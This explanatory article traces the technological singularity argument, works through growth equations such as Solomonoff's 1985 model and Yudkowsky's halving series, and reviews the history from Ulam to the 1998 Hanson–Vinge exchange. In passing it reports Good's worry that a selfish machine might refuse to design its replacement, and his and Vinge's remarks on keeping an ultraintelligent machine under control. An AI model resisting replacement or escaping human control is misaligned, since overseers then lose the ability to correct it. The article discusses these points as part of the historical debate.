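# The technological singularity: self-improving research and the claim of infinite change in finite time

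## The claim, its five steps and the kinds of growth it depends on

The technological singularity is a supposed future point at which machine-driven progress outruns human understanding. In the strict version, progress becomes infinite by a date that can be calculated in advance. The argument is that research makes computers faster, so if machines come to do the research, faster computers will speed it up and each improvement will arrive sooner than the last. If the waiting times shrink quickly enough, infinitely many improvements fit into a few years.

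The idea took shape between the 1950s and the 1990s, mostly among computer scientists and science-fiction writers, and economists have since supplied much of the mathematics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, reports that leading AI companies increasingly discuss having an AI system design and build its own successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI systems to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Whether such a process could keep accelerating, and how far, depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

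### The five steps

The argument is easiest to follow for computer speed, which has an obvious unit.

1. Research makes computers faster.
2. Machines come to do that research.
3. Faster computers then speed up the research in proportion. A machine researcher on hardware twice as fast finishes a year's work in six months.
4. Every round of research brings a further gain, without limit.
5. No part of a round needs a minimum time.

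The conclusion is that infinitely many rounds take place, and change becomes infinite, by a definite date.

Steps 1 and 2 alone would change little, because machine researchers working at a fixed human pace would continue the existing trend, perhaps more cheaply. Step 3 creates a feedback loop in which the product of the research sets the pace of the research. The roboticist Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote this step as an equation in which computers create knowledge at a rate proportional to their own speed. This proportionality is a strong condition because it must hold for the whole round, including any experiment or factory work that a faster thinker still has to wait for.

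The infinite result depends on steps 4 and 5. If the gains shrink, so that the first round adds 1 unit of speed, the second 1/2, the third 1/4 and so on, then even infinitely many rounds add only 2 units in total. Step 4 therefore has to mean that the gains together exceed every finite total, which they certainly do if each round doubles the speed. Step 5 is needed because if every round took at least, say, a week, only finitely many rounds would fit in before any given date, and their finite gains would add up to a finite result.

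*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, through software, chip technology and chip production. Their lags differ a good deal, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory.

The simplest version with numbers comes from a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes. Computing speed doubles with every two years of work, where the researchers doing the work count the years. At the start the researchers run at human speed, so the first doubling takes two calendar years. Then they run twice as fast. They still need two years of work for the next doubling, but they get through it in one calendar year. The third doubling takes six months, the fourth three months, and the total is

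2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years.

The rounds add up to four years even though the list never ends. After the first round, two years remain until year four. The second round uses one of them, and the third uses half of the year that is left. Each later round also uses half of the remaining time, so no round goes past year four, and the time left eventually becomes shorter than any given length.

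After ten doublings, the computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and about a day and a half remains before the series ends. After twenty, they are about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain. The machines must design, build and switch on the next computer in the first of those two minutes. The arithmetic allows this, and step 5 is the assumption that it is also possible in practice.

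Chalmers distinguishes a "speed explosion", or runaway growth in speed, from growth in how well machines think. He notes that if each new machine were twice as fast and also 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years.

### Four kinds of growth

Exponential growth cannot become infinite in finite time, although people often describe the singularity as the result of such growth. The distinctions between kinds of growth therefore matter more here than usual.

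Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time is constant. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes every exponential. Hyperbolic growth is a kind of super-exponential growth that passes every finite level before a definite date, a property mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

The table compares one curve of each kind. All four start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of a quarter of a unit per year.

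| Year | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential (double exponential) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 3.06 | 4 |
| 3.9 | 1.98 | 2.65 | 5.21 | 40 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 8 | 3 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |
| 12 | 4 | 20.1 | 194 million | no value |

The hyperbolic column is the halving series as a smooth curve. Speed reaches 2 at year two and 4 at year three, and has no finite value at year four. The double exponential becomes enormous but has a finite value at every date, so super-exponential growth need not reach infinity in finite time. At year two these two columns differ by less than 5%, so anyone measuring them then, with ordinary measurement error, would struggle to tell which one would become infinite two years later.

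A single equation produces the linear, exponential and hyperbolic columns:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of whatever is growing, such as computer speed, dA/dt is its growth rate, and the constant k scales that rate. The exponent r determines how strongly the current level affects further growth. If r = 0, there is no feedback and growth is linear. If r = 1/2, the level rises roughly with the square of time, faster than linear growth but slower than exponential growth.

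For r = 1, the equation is dA/dt = kA. Dividing by A and integrating gives

A = A₀e^(kt),

where A₀ is the starting level. This is exponential growth. One can put in any time t, however late, and get a finite number.

For r = 2, the equation is dA/dt = kA². Dividing by A² and integrating gives 1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, and therefore

A = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t).

As t approaches 1/(kA₀), the denominator approaches zero and A grows without bound. In the table, A₀ is 1 and k is 1/4, so this happens at year four.

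Under this equation, A becomes infinite at a finite date if r is above 1, but not if r is 1 or less. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. For r = 2 that factor is a half, which gives the halving series. For r = 1.1 it is about 0.93, and the total time is still finite, because waiting times that shrink by a fixed fraction always add up to a finite total. For r = 1 every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many of them take forever. For any r below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

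The timing of the singularity depends on how far the exponent r is above 1. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for a range of exponents and found that as r falls towards 1 the singularity "recedes farther and farther into the future". At the pace used in the table, the equation reaches infinity in 4 years with an exponent of 2, in 40 years with 1.1 and in 400 years with 1.01. An exponent barely above 1 still produces a singularity mathematically, but anyone alive today would see something close to ordinary exponential growth.

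The five steps lead to r = 2 if a given amount of research always improves speed by the same percentage. The absolute gain from that research is then proportional to A. By step 3, the amount of research done per year is also proportional to A, because the researchers run on the computers they improve. The rate of growth is the product of the two, so it is proportional to A². (If each small gain speeds up the work immediately, instead of at the end of a round, k is a little larger and the date moves from 4 years to about 2.9.) Anything that makes later improvements harder to find lowers r, and if r falls to 1 or below, speed no longer becomes infinite at a definite date.

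### Four things called "the singularity"

Outside mathematics, people use the word "singularity" more loosely. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings in the literature, many of which writers mix freely. Four of them are enough to sort out most disagreements.

The term "singularity" sometimes means a limit on prediction. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described it as "a point where our old models must be discarded" and expected superhuman intelligence to bring it about. The claim is that people cannot predict what minds cleverer than their own will do. It concerns human knowledge and does not depend on any particular growth curve.

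The second sense of "singularity" is an intelligence explosion, the statistician I. J. Good's name for a chain in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers considers this the core sense of the word, whether or not the machines also become faster or anything goes to infinity.

Others use "the singularity" to mean steadily accelerating technology. The best-known advocate of this view is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues in *The law of accelerating returns* that technology has advanced exponentially, and in places "double" exponentially, with the rate of growth itself growing. Even double exponential growth has a finite value at every date.

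The last meaning is the literal finite-time singularity, which Chalmers calls the "very strict sense". The five steps are an argument for this one.

Kurzweil accepts that technology is accelerating and that prediction has a limit, but he rejects the claim that growth becomes infinite. When the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticised his use of exponential curves, Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that "discussions of infinity are not relevant". He compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer can hardly see, where densities are large but finite. He agrees with Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere, and gives the early internet as an example. When the network grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 40,000, a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million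 to 20 million and then 40 million. The curve had the same shape, but the effect on the world was far greater.

Yudkowsky, on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that the bold forms of the first three views contradict one another. For example, someone who forecasts the year 2099 by extending today's smooth curves assumes both that minds beyond human understanding will not make the forecast worthless and that smarter researchers will not make progress depart from those curves.

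Confusing these meanings leads to bad arguments both for and against the singularity. Sandberg complains that people assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and then dismiss the subject as unphysical. A proof that nothing can become infinite would not refute the other three ideas. Impressive progress in AI is evidence for acceleration, but by itself it is very weak evidence for step 4 or step 5.

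### Who expects an actual infinity

Sandberg lists infinite progress among nine meanings of "singularity" but remarks that "few, if any" find it plausible. He names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory puts an infinite amount of information at the final moment of a collapsing universe. That is quite different from a forecast about computers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is built around equations in which a quantity reaches infinity in finite time, but its author is unsure whether anyone in the field believes this will really happen.

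The people who derived such equations earlier also doubted the infinite result. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Solomonoff calculated a date he called the "infinity point", and warned in the same passage that infinities in science usually signal a breakdown of the equations. Kurzweil also worked out formulas for hyperbolic growth, in the appendix to a 2005 book, but according to *Singularity as phase transition* (2011), he set the result aside because "it is hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world of finite matter and energy.

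Sandberg argues that a simplified model need not hold for all time, which seems right. A biologist can use an exponential for bacteria in a dish, knowing that the curve will bend into an S-shape when food or space runs short. A hyperbola could fit the growth of machine capability in the same way, over some stretch, until some limit takes hold, even though nobody accepts that the growth would become infinite. Some economists would still object to using such an equation. Sandberg is replying to work that rejects any model in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time, and also any model in which knowledge starts from zero at some moment in the finite past. An exponent above 1 fails the first test and an exponent below 1 fails the second, which leaves only an exponent of exactly 1, meaning exponential growth.

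People who take the equations seriously disagree about how long that stretch is. If the halving series fails after three doublings, three and a half years have passed and computers are 8 times as fast. If it fails after ten, less than six more months have passed and computers are 1,024 times as fast. Both speeds are finite, but the second is 128 times the first.

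## Origins of the idea, 1958 to 1998

The five steps took nearly forty years to assemble. Of the nine texts that developed the idea from 1958 to 1996, only Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's include a quantity that goes to infinity, and neither author stood by that result as a forecast.

### Machines that design machines

The word "singularity" was applied to technological progress before anyone argued that self-improving research could produce infinite change in finite time. The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957. In an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He gave no date and did not mention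 machines doing research. He may not have been describing infinite change either. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes as close as one likes to every number, rather than simply growing without limit. If the two men meant the term technically, which nobody can now establish, they were describing something closer to a loss of predictability.

Step 2, in which machines take over the research, came from Good. In a 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only slightly more. People could educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good expected an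 "explosive" development of science at that point. His footnote defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", a definition that a finite rate of progress can satisfy.

Good saw ways the chain might break. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. There might also be a ceiling on machine intelligence, in which case computers would be superb at retrieving information and uninspired at everything else. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. An editor of the volume was less sure and added a note that some problems, such as psychical research, might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

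Good's better-known version is a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge, who quoted the passage in 1993, thought Good had stopped short of the disturbing implication that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

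Good's 1965 argument is valid for one round of improvement, because a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. It does not follow that its successor will be better by the same margin or arrive sooner, and Good gave no reason to think so. His argument therefore leaves out step 4 (gains without limit) and step 5 (no minimum time for a round), the two steps that an infinite result needs most.

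Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the creation of machines more intelligent than people. The earliest example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as "impenetrable" as the tangled space-time in the middle of a black hole. General relativity does have an infinity there, since density grows without bound, but Vinge used the image only for its impenetrability, to make a claim about understanding. As evidence, he wrote that science-fiction writers could no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead unless they included a nuclear war to hold progress back.

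In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, an online list of his work, Vinge calls the column "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". He told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he had first used the term on a panel in 1982, and that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing". Von Neumann had imagined technology becoming too advanced to follow, while Vinge thought this would happen because something smarter than humans would be doing the inventing. In an interview excerpt from the 1990s that Elon University has preserved, he called his own vision "very narrow" compared with the other apocalyptic ones in circulation.

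### The first infinity

In the 1985 essay that contains the infinity point, Solomonoff described the future of AI as a series of milestones. Milestone A, already past, was the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College, which AI researchers treat as the start of their field. He gave intervals for the rest, and the calendar years below come from adding those intervals up, counting "a few years" as three.

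| Milestone | Solomonoff's interval | Full range | If B takes 2 to 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: a general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985; 2 to 25 "much more likely" | 1986–2035 | 1987–2010 |
| C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself; D: a machine that can read almost any English text | 5 to 10 years after B | 1991–2045 | 1992–2020 |
| E: near-human problem solving in chosen fields | a few years after C and D | 1994–2048 | 1995–2023 |
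| F: capacity near that of all computer scientists together | about 10 years after E | 2004–2058 | 2005–2033 |
| G: many times that capacity | about 11 years after F | 2015–2069 | 2016–2044 |

Solomonoff wrote that the step from B to C and D might take "as little as" five or ten years, so the late dates are not firm upper limits.

Step 3 appears at milestone F. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand people really advanced computer science, and he imagined ten thousand copies of the milestone E machine joining them. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. He reasoned that once the artificial community was as large as the human one, the halving time would fall to two years. As far as these texts show, this is the first statement that the product of the research would determine how fast the research advanced.

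A separate estimate, based on costs, puts the start in about 2025. Hardware equal to one human brain might cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion then and, after forty more years of halving, about $100 million. With continued spending of $10 million a year, Solomonoff's equations reach infinity 11 years later, in about 2036. "Infinity is a bit high", he remarked. Rather than infinite growth, he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 was very likely in those 11 years, which is how he reached milestone G.

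He came to doubt his numbers too late to change them, and said in an afterword that his cost estimate for a brain-equivalent machine might be 3 to 10 times too low. But he also suspected that he had overestimated the size of the machine needed to match the whole community by at least the same factor, because the parts of one large machine can share all their information, while scientists have to talk to each other.

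### Engineering, hardware and a shorter time scale

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that popularised nanotechnology, or manufacturing at the scale of molecules, extended the idea from computer science to all of engineering. Drexler expected software to take over design work from human engineers, including the design of computers, and so speed up every other technology. He expected rapid progress but also limits, and the book has a chapter on the limits to growth. The writer Mitchell Porter (1997), in *COMP/MISC*, attributes to him a rough upper bound of a million times human speed for minds made of ordinary matter. That speed is still finite, with a year's thinking taking about half a minute. Drexler also thought people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely, a view Vinge later attacked at length.

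In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated when computer hardware would match the brain. He extrapolated the falling price of computation and expected supercomputers to reach that point before 2010. His method, which he described again in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), starts from the retina because it is the best-understood large circuit in the nervous system. Programs that detect edges and motion as the retina does would need about a billion computations a second. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain multiplies this by ten thousand. The forecast assumes steady exponential growth, which does not become infinite in finite time. Moravec's equations for a finite-time singularity came a decade later.

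Such estimates were uncertain. At a workshop in August 1992, which Vinge described the following year, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away. Some thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assumed, in which case those computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

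Vinge's own essay, which he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, added the claim that each round of improvement would be shorter than the last. Greater-than-human minds would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He argued by analogy with the difference between animals and humans. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run the same kind of simulation at higher speed should bring a similar jump. The analogy makes one large jump plausible, but it provides little evidence about whether the next would be as large or come sooner, and Vinge offered no figures for either. He called the result an "exponential runaway", although what he described would be faster than exponential.

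### Who wrote the halving series

Solomonoff's 1985 essay gives only one step, from four years to two, of the halving series often credited to him, and then switches to equations. In his essay, the number of researchers grows because cheaper computers let a fixed budget buy more of them, whereas in the halving series the same researchers run faster without any further purchases.

The earliest dated statement of the series appears to be an email that Yudkowsky (1996) sent on 16 November 1996 to the mailing list of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists. Yudkowsky wrote that computing power doubles every two years, that with machines as the researchers it doubles every two *subjective* years, and that it therefore "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence". The four years are the sum of the series, but the email does not list the terms. Two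 days later Yudkowsky announced a web page called *Staring into the Singularity*. A passage from that essay, copied by the blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, lists the terms down to a month and a half. The wording may be later than 1996, because a revised edition, which an online reading list dates to May 2001 (*Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*), was in circulation by 2005.

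In January 1997 Porter wrote that the doubling time would fall to one year, then half a year, "and so on", and named Yudkowsky as the source. Credit for the series therefore belongs to Yudkowsky, who published it in November 1996 on a mailing list and a web page rather than in print. Porter added that if matter allows at most a millionfold speed-up, the series ends after twenty doublings, by which time the machines would have lived through forty subjective years.

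Yudkowsky's email answered the economist Robin Hanson, who had pointed out that the outcome depends on how quickly getting smarter becomes harder. If the difficulty rises fast enough, smarter beings might take longer over each improvement than their predecessors did. Yudkowsky argued that ever faster chips would outpace any growth in the task's difficulty. Unlimited speed would finish any finite task, but this argument assumes what Hanson was questioning, because designing the next chip is itself a task that might get harder. Hanson (1996) replied in two lines the next day that computing power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky still needed to justify the doubling every two subjective years. Another subscriber, Eugene Leitl (1996), objected that the first premise was already failing, because the rate at which computers could move data in and out of memory was hardly rising.

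Yudkowsky gave up the literal reading within two years. In September 1998 he told the same list that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever.

### The forecasts in December 2026

In 1962 Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that one would exist within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without such a machine. AI systems now outdo people at many intellectual tasks, but none yet far surpasses people at all of them, as Good's definition requires.

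Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 is four years away.

The dates attached to the halving series have passed. The version of Yudkowsky's essay that Papworth copied gives 2021. *Nanotechnology*, a message to the Extropians list from November 1996, gives about 2025. It assumes that the brain performs 10^17 operations a second, that computers of the day performed 10^12, and that computing power doubles every 18 months. Closing that gap takes nearly 17 doublings, or 25 years, which leads to 2021. The shrinking doublings that follow add three more years. Moravec's figure for the brain was ten thousand times lower, but using it makes the date only about twenty years earlier. Because the extrapolation is exponential, even enormous disagreements about the brain change the date only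 modestly, which makes the dates look more secure than they are.

Solomonoff's ranges are hard to refute, since the one for milestone G covers more than half a century. He was less accurate about the order of events. He regarded milestone B, a general theory of problem solving, as the critical bottleneck, and expected machines that read English to come after it. Language models now read almost any English text and are at least near human level in parts of mathematics, but there is still no agreed general theory behind them. He was right that such a machine would have to learn the language from examples, because programming in every shade of meaning would be too arduous. He tentatively set the start at about 2025, with machines adding as much capacity as the whole human community of computer scientists, but this had not happened by December 2026. Even if one accepted his equations, the infinity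 point would therefore fall later than 2036.

### The 1998 exchange

The first sustained public criticism came in 1998. Hanson invited 34 people, including Good, Drexler and Moravec, to comment on Vinge's essay for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. Anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson was the only economist among the thirteen, as two others he had invited, Brad De Long and Hal Varian, did not contribute. A 2013 book chapter by Brin, Broderick and colleagues reprinted several of the comments.

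Infinity dropped out of the dispute almost at once. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford remarked that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. Suppose that a drag growing with the cube of A appears in the hyperbolic equation dA/dt = kA², so that

dA/dt = kA² − cA³.

If A starts below k/c, it now levels off at that value, however small the constant c is. If c is very small, A would rise enormously first, and nobody measuring the early part of the curve would notice the drag. Benford's remark holds only if the drag grows faster than the feedback, since a loss proportional to A can delay the infinity without preventing it. Vinge readily conceded the main point. He said in three of his replies that he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and he called that implication the greatest weakness of the word "singularity".

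The remaining question was speed. Hanson's comment considered an engineer whose job is to make itself 1% smarter. If the job stays equally hard, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first, so the job should get harder. He noted that average IQ scores had risen greatly over the century without accelerating, and that computers had made chip engineers far more capable for decades without speeding up the rate at which chips improved. He added an economic argument that a smarter or faster worker lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, which raises output once, so the claim that growth stays faster from then on needs a further argument.

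On 7 September Hanson pressed Vinge on timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines might transform the world over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected it within a few years of their arrival. Vinge still relied on the analogy with evolution, which Hanson took to mean that faster processors make progress faster. This seemed inconsistent with history. Progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while the human brain kept the same speed, and computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much change in the rate of progress.

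The best reply came from Hal Finney, a programmer on the list. He suggested that computers might so far have been too small a share of the world's total thinking power to make a difference, and that further doublings would have a noticeable effect once their share exceeded that of human brains. This weakens Hanson's second point, because growth in a minor input can go unnoticed for a long time. Hanson answered that this still meant a doubling perhaps every two years, and he doubted that was fast enough for what Vinge had described. By the end, Hanson had concluded that Vinge was unwilling to defend his opinions about speed.

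The philosopher Max More raised a different objection. He had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but argued that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money, and work with slower people and organisations. Improving intelligence might therefore take years, decades or centuries, which would be rapid by historical standards but not a break in history. Vinge replied by referring back to his reasons for expecting a very fast transition, without addressing the point about waiting. He added that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer" and that he hoped for one.

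Vinge also offered an objection, written as an essay that someone might write in 2050 to explain why none of it had happened. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. In the counterpoint, the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed amount, and a millionfold improvement brings only about twenty equal steps. Vinge did not present this as true, and he admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness". But when he ranked the possible outcomes in mid-September, he put a failure to manage the complexity of software second, behind a very sudden takeoff.

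In Vinge's story the counterpoint keeps machines from ever reaching human level, but it would also matter if they reached it. Suppose that machines take over chip research, that a given amount of their work always improves speed by the same percentage, and that the pace of their work is proportional to the logarithm of their hardware's speed. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A multiplied by its logarithm, instead of to A². Speed grows as a double exponential, so it never becomes infinite.

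## Solomonoff's 1985 equations, and researchers who run on their own chips

Solomonoff assumed in 1985 that research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers, most of whom would eventually be machines. His infinity point follows from that assumption in a few lines of calculus. Vinge countered with a case in which research speeds up only with the logarithm of computing power, and nothing becomes infinite.

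### From two equations to an infinity

Solomonoff worked with two changing quantities. One is c, the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, where c = 1 means the human community alone. The other is x, the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. A constant R stands for yearly spending on machines that work as computer scientists. The first equation is

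dc/dt = Rx.

Each year's spending adds machines to the community, and more of them as computing gets cheaper. If R = 1, a year's budget at the starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community. In Solomonoff's example, machines equal to the whole community cost $100 million and the budget is $10 million a year, so R = 0.1.

The second equation is

d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The left side is the percentage rate at which computing improves, so doubling the size of the community doubles that rate. A is a constant here, unlike the growing level A in dA/dt = kA^r. At the time, the human community alone was doubling x every four years, so 4A = ln 2, or A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173.

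Since d(ln x)/dt is the same as (dx/dt)/x, the second equation becomes dx/dt = Acx. Dividing the first equation by this one removes both time and x from the right side:

dc/dx = R/(Ac), or c dc = (R/A) dx.

Integrating from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives

(c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1).

Multiplying by A and rearranging gives Rx = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. But Rx is the growth rate of the community, so

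dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Integration produces the square. Once the community is large, each further tenfold increase in its size brings a roughly hundredfold gain in computing power per dollar, and that computing power supplies the next researchers. Once c is well above 1, the equation is nearly identical to the hyperbolic equation with an exponent of 2.

If R = 0, the right side is zero at c = 1. Nobody buys machines, the community stays as it is, and costs keep halving every four years. Any positive R pushes c above 1, and the squared term then dominates, so c eventually reaches infinity however small the budget is.

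### How much the date depends on money

The time needed for a small increase in c is that increase divided by the growth rate. Adding up these times from c = 1 to infinity gives the date:

T = ∫₁^∞ dc / [A(c² − 1)/2 + R].

The total is finite because the terms shrink like 1/c². For R above A/2, or about 0.087, the integral is

T = (2/(Aq)) arctan q, where q = √(2R/A − 1).

For smaller R it is

T = (1/(Ap)) ln[(1 + p)/(1 − p)], where p = √(1 − 2R/A).

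| R | Yearly spending in Solomonoff's example | Years to infinity, as Solomonoff printed them | Years to infinity, by direct integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | $10 million | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | $1 million | 21.51 | 21.38 |

Solomonoff's figures are all a little over a month too late, though this does not affect his argument. He did not explain how he got them, but solving the equations numerically in steps of about a hundredth of a year would produce a lag of this size, because each step uses the growth rate from its start even though the rate rises during the step.

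The date of infinite progress depends little on the budget, because a poorly funded laboratory can wait for computer prices to fall. Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long. At very low budgets, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, the time computers take to become ten times cheaper if their price halves every four years. Under these equations, someone spending $10,000 a year would bring about infinite progress in 47 years.

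That result is a reason to be suspicious of the equations. It depends on the human community halving the cost of computing every four years for as long as necessary, at no charge to the laboratory. Solomonoff also left out the possibility that each percentage gain takes more research than the last. If that effect is strong enough, it can remove the infinity.

### The hundredfold fallback

Solomonoff thought the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling forever. They had kept falling, he wrote, only because radically new technologies kept arriving: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then large-scale integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming to cut costs by several more orders of magnitude. Beyond that, people had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

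He therefore fell back on growth by a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years, which he thought very likely. This sounds like a large retreat from infinity, but the equations come close to infinity before they reach it. With R = 0.1, they give the following:

| Size of the community (c) | Years from the start | Computing power per dollar (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 87 |
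| 100 | 10.88 | 8,700 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 870,000 |
| infinite | 11.00 | infinite |

The community takes nearly half of the 11 years to double. It reaches 100 times its original size only about six weeks before the infinity point, so the fallback still depends on the equations holding for almost the whole period. Computing costs have to halve 13 times in that period, and by the end they are halving every 15 days. If the artificial researchers had no effect on costs, and these kept halving every four years, the same budget would expand the community to only 4.3 times its original size.

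Solomonoff had also assumed a thousandfold fall in costs during the forty years before the start. Together, the two falls come to a factor of nearly nine million since 1985, or almost seven orders of magnitude. That is perhaps more than the technologies he could foresee would have provided. The hundredfold figure is finite, but "very likely" still seems too confident for it.

Later writers also treat the infinity as a sign that the equations stop applying. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that something missing from the model must take over before the date when the model reaches infinity. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) predicts "only a finite, but significant factor of improvement" in practice. It predicted that the necessary conditions would be met in 2023, when hardware would run simulated brains faster than real ones while using less energy. That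 date has passed without such simulations.

Solomonoff illustrated how large a hundredfold gain would be by asking the reader to imagine the main advances of the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear power and the digital computer, all arriving in a single year. He wrote that any one of them might take a person years to understand. He hoped the machines would explain new technologies to people, and thought it foolish to use any technology that people could not understand.

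Solomonoff added as an afterthought that one large machine should produce more than many separate ones because its parts share all their information. If so, multiplying a machine's capacity by n would multiply its scientific output by much more than n, and the singularity would come sooner.

He did not put this into the equations, but it is easy to do. Replacing c with c^λ in the second equation changes the result to

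dc/dt = A(c^(λ+1) − 1)/(λ + 1) + R.

Solomonoff's original version has λ = 1. With λ = 2, doubling the community quadruples its output, and for R = 0.1 the infinity occurs after 6.9 years instead of 11. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. With λ = 1/2, doubling the community raises its output by only 41%, and the infinity occurs after 17.9 years. Duplication alone delays the infinity but doesn't prevent it, since λ + 1 is greater than 1 for every positive λ.

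### Minds that speed up with their chips

Better chips add researchers in Solomonoff's equations, whereas in Yudkowsky's halving series they speed up the existing researchers. Yudkowsky wrote the series as an equation in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias.

The post imagines Intel's engineers as uploads, meaning human minds running as software, on the chips their own factories produce. Everyone else runs on these chips too, including customers and factory investors, and robots and sensors speed up along with the minds. Yudkowsky called this "not the tiniest bit realistic". He considered it the less interesting case because it makes minds faster but not smarter. He chose it because the mathematics is simple.

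Suppose first that the researchers are ordinary people. Moore's law then gives a computer speed of

s = e^t,

where t is time and one unit of time is however long speed takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. With a doubling time of 18 months, that is 26 months.

People think at a constant speed, so history cannot show whether progress depends on calendar time or on the time researchers spend working. The two have always gone together. Yudkowsky thought working time much the more plausible cause. If y is the total working time that the researchers have experienced, speed is e^y rather than e^t. For uploads, the two kinds of time come apart, because researchers on chips of speed s experience s years of work in one calendar year. Therefore

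dy/dt = s = e^y.

To solve this, one moves e^y to the left, which gives e^(−y) dy = dt. Integrating both sides gives e^(−y) = C − t, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t).

C is a constant that depends on the starting point. If the researchers start at human speed, with y = 0 at t = 0, then C = 1. The speed of the chips is s = 1/(C − t), so both the speed and the amount of research become infinite at t = C, 26 months after the start. The halving series in whole steps would take 36 months.

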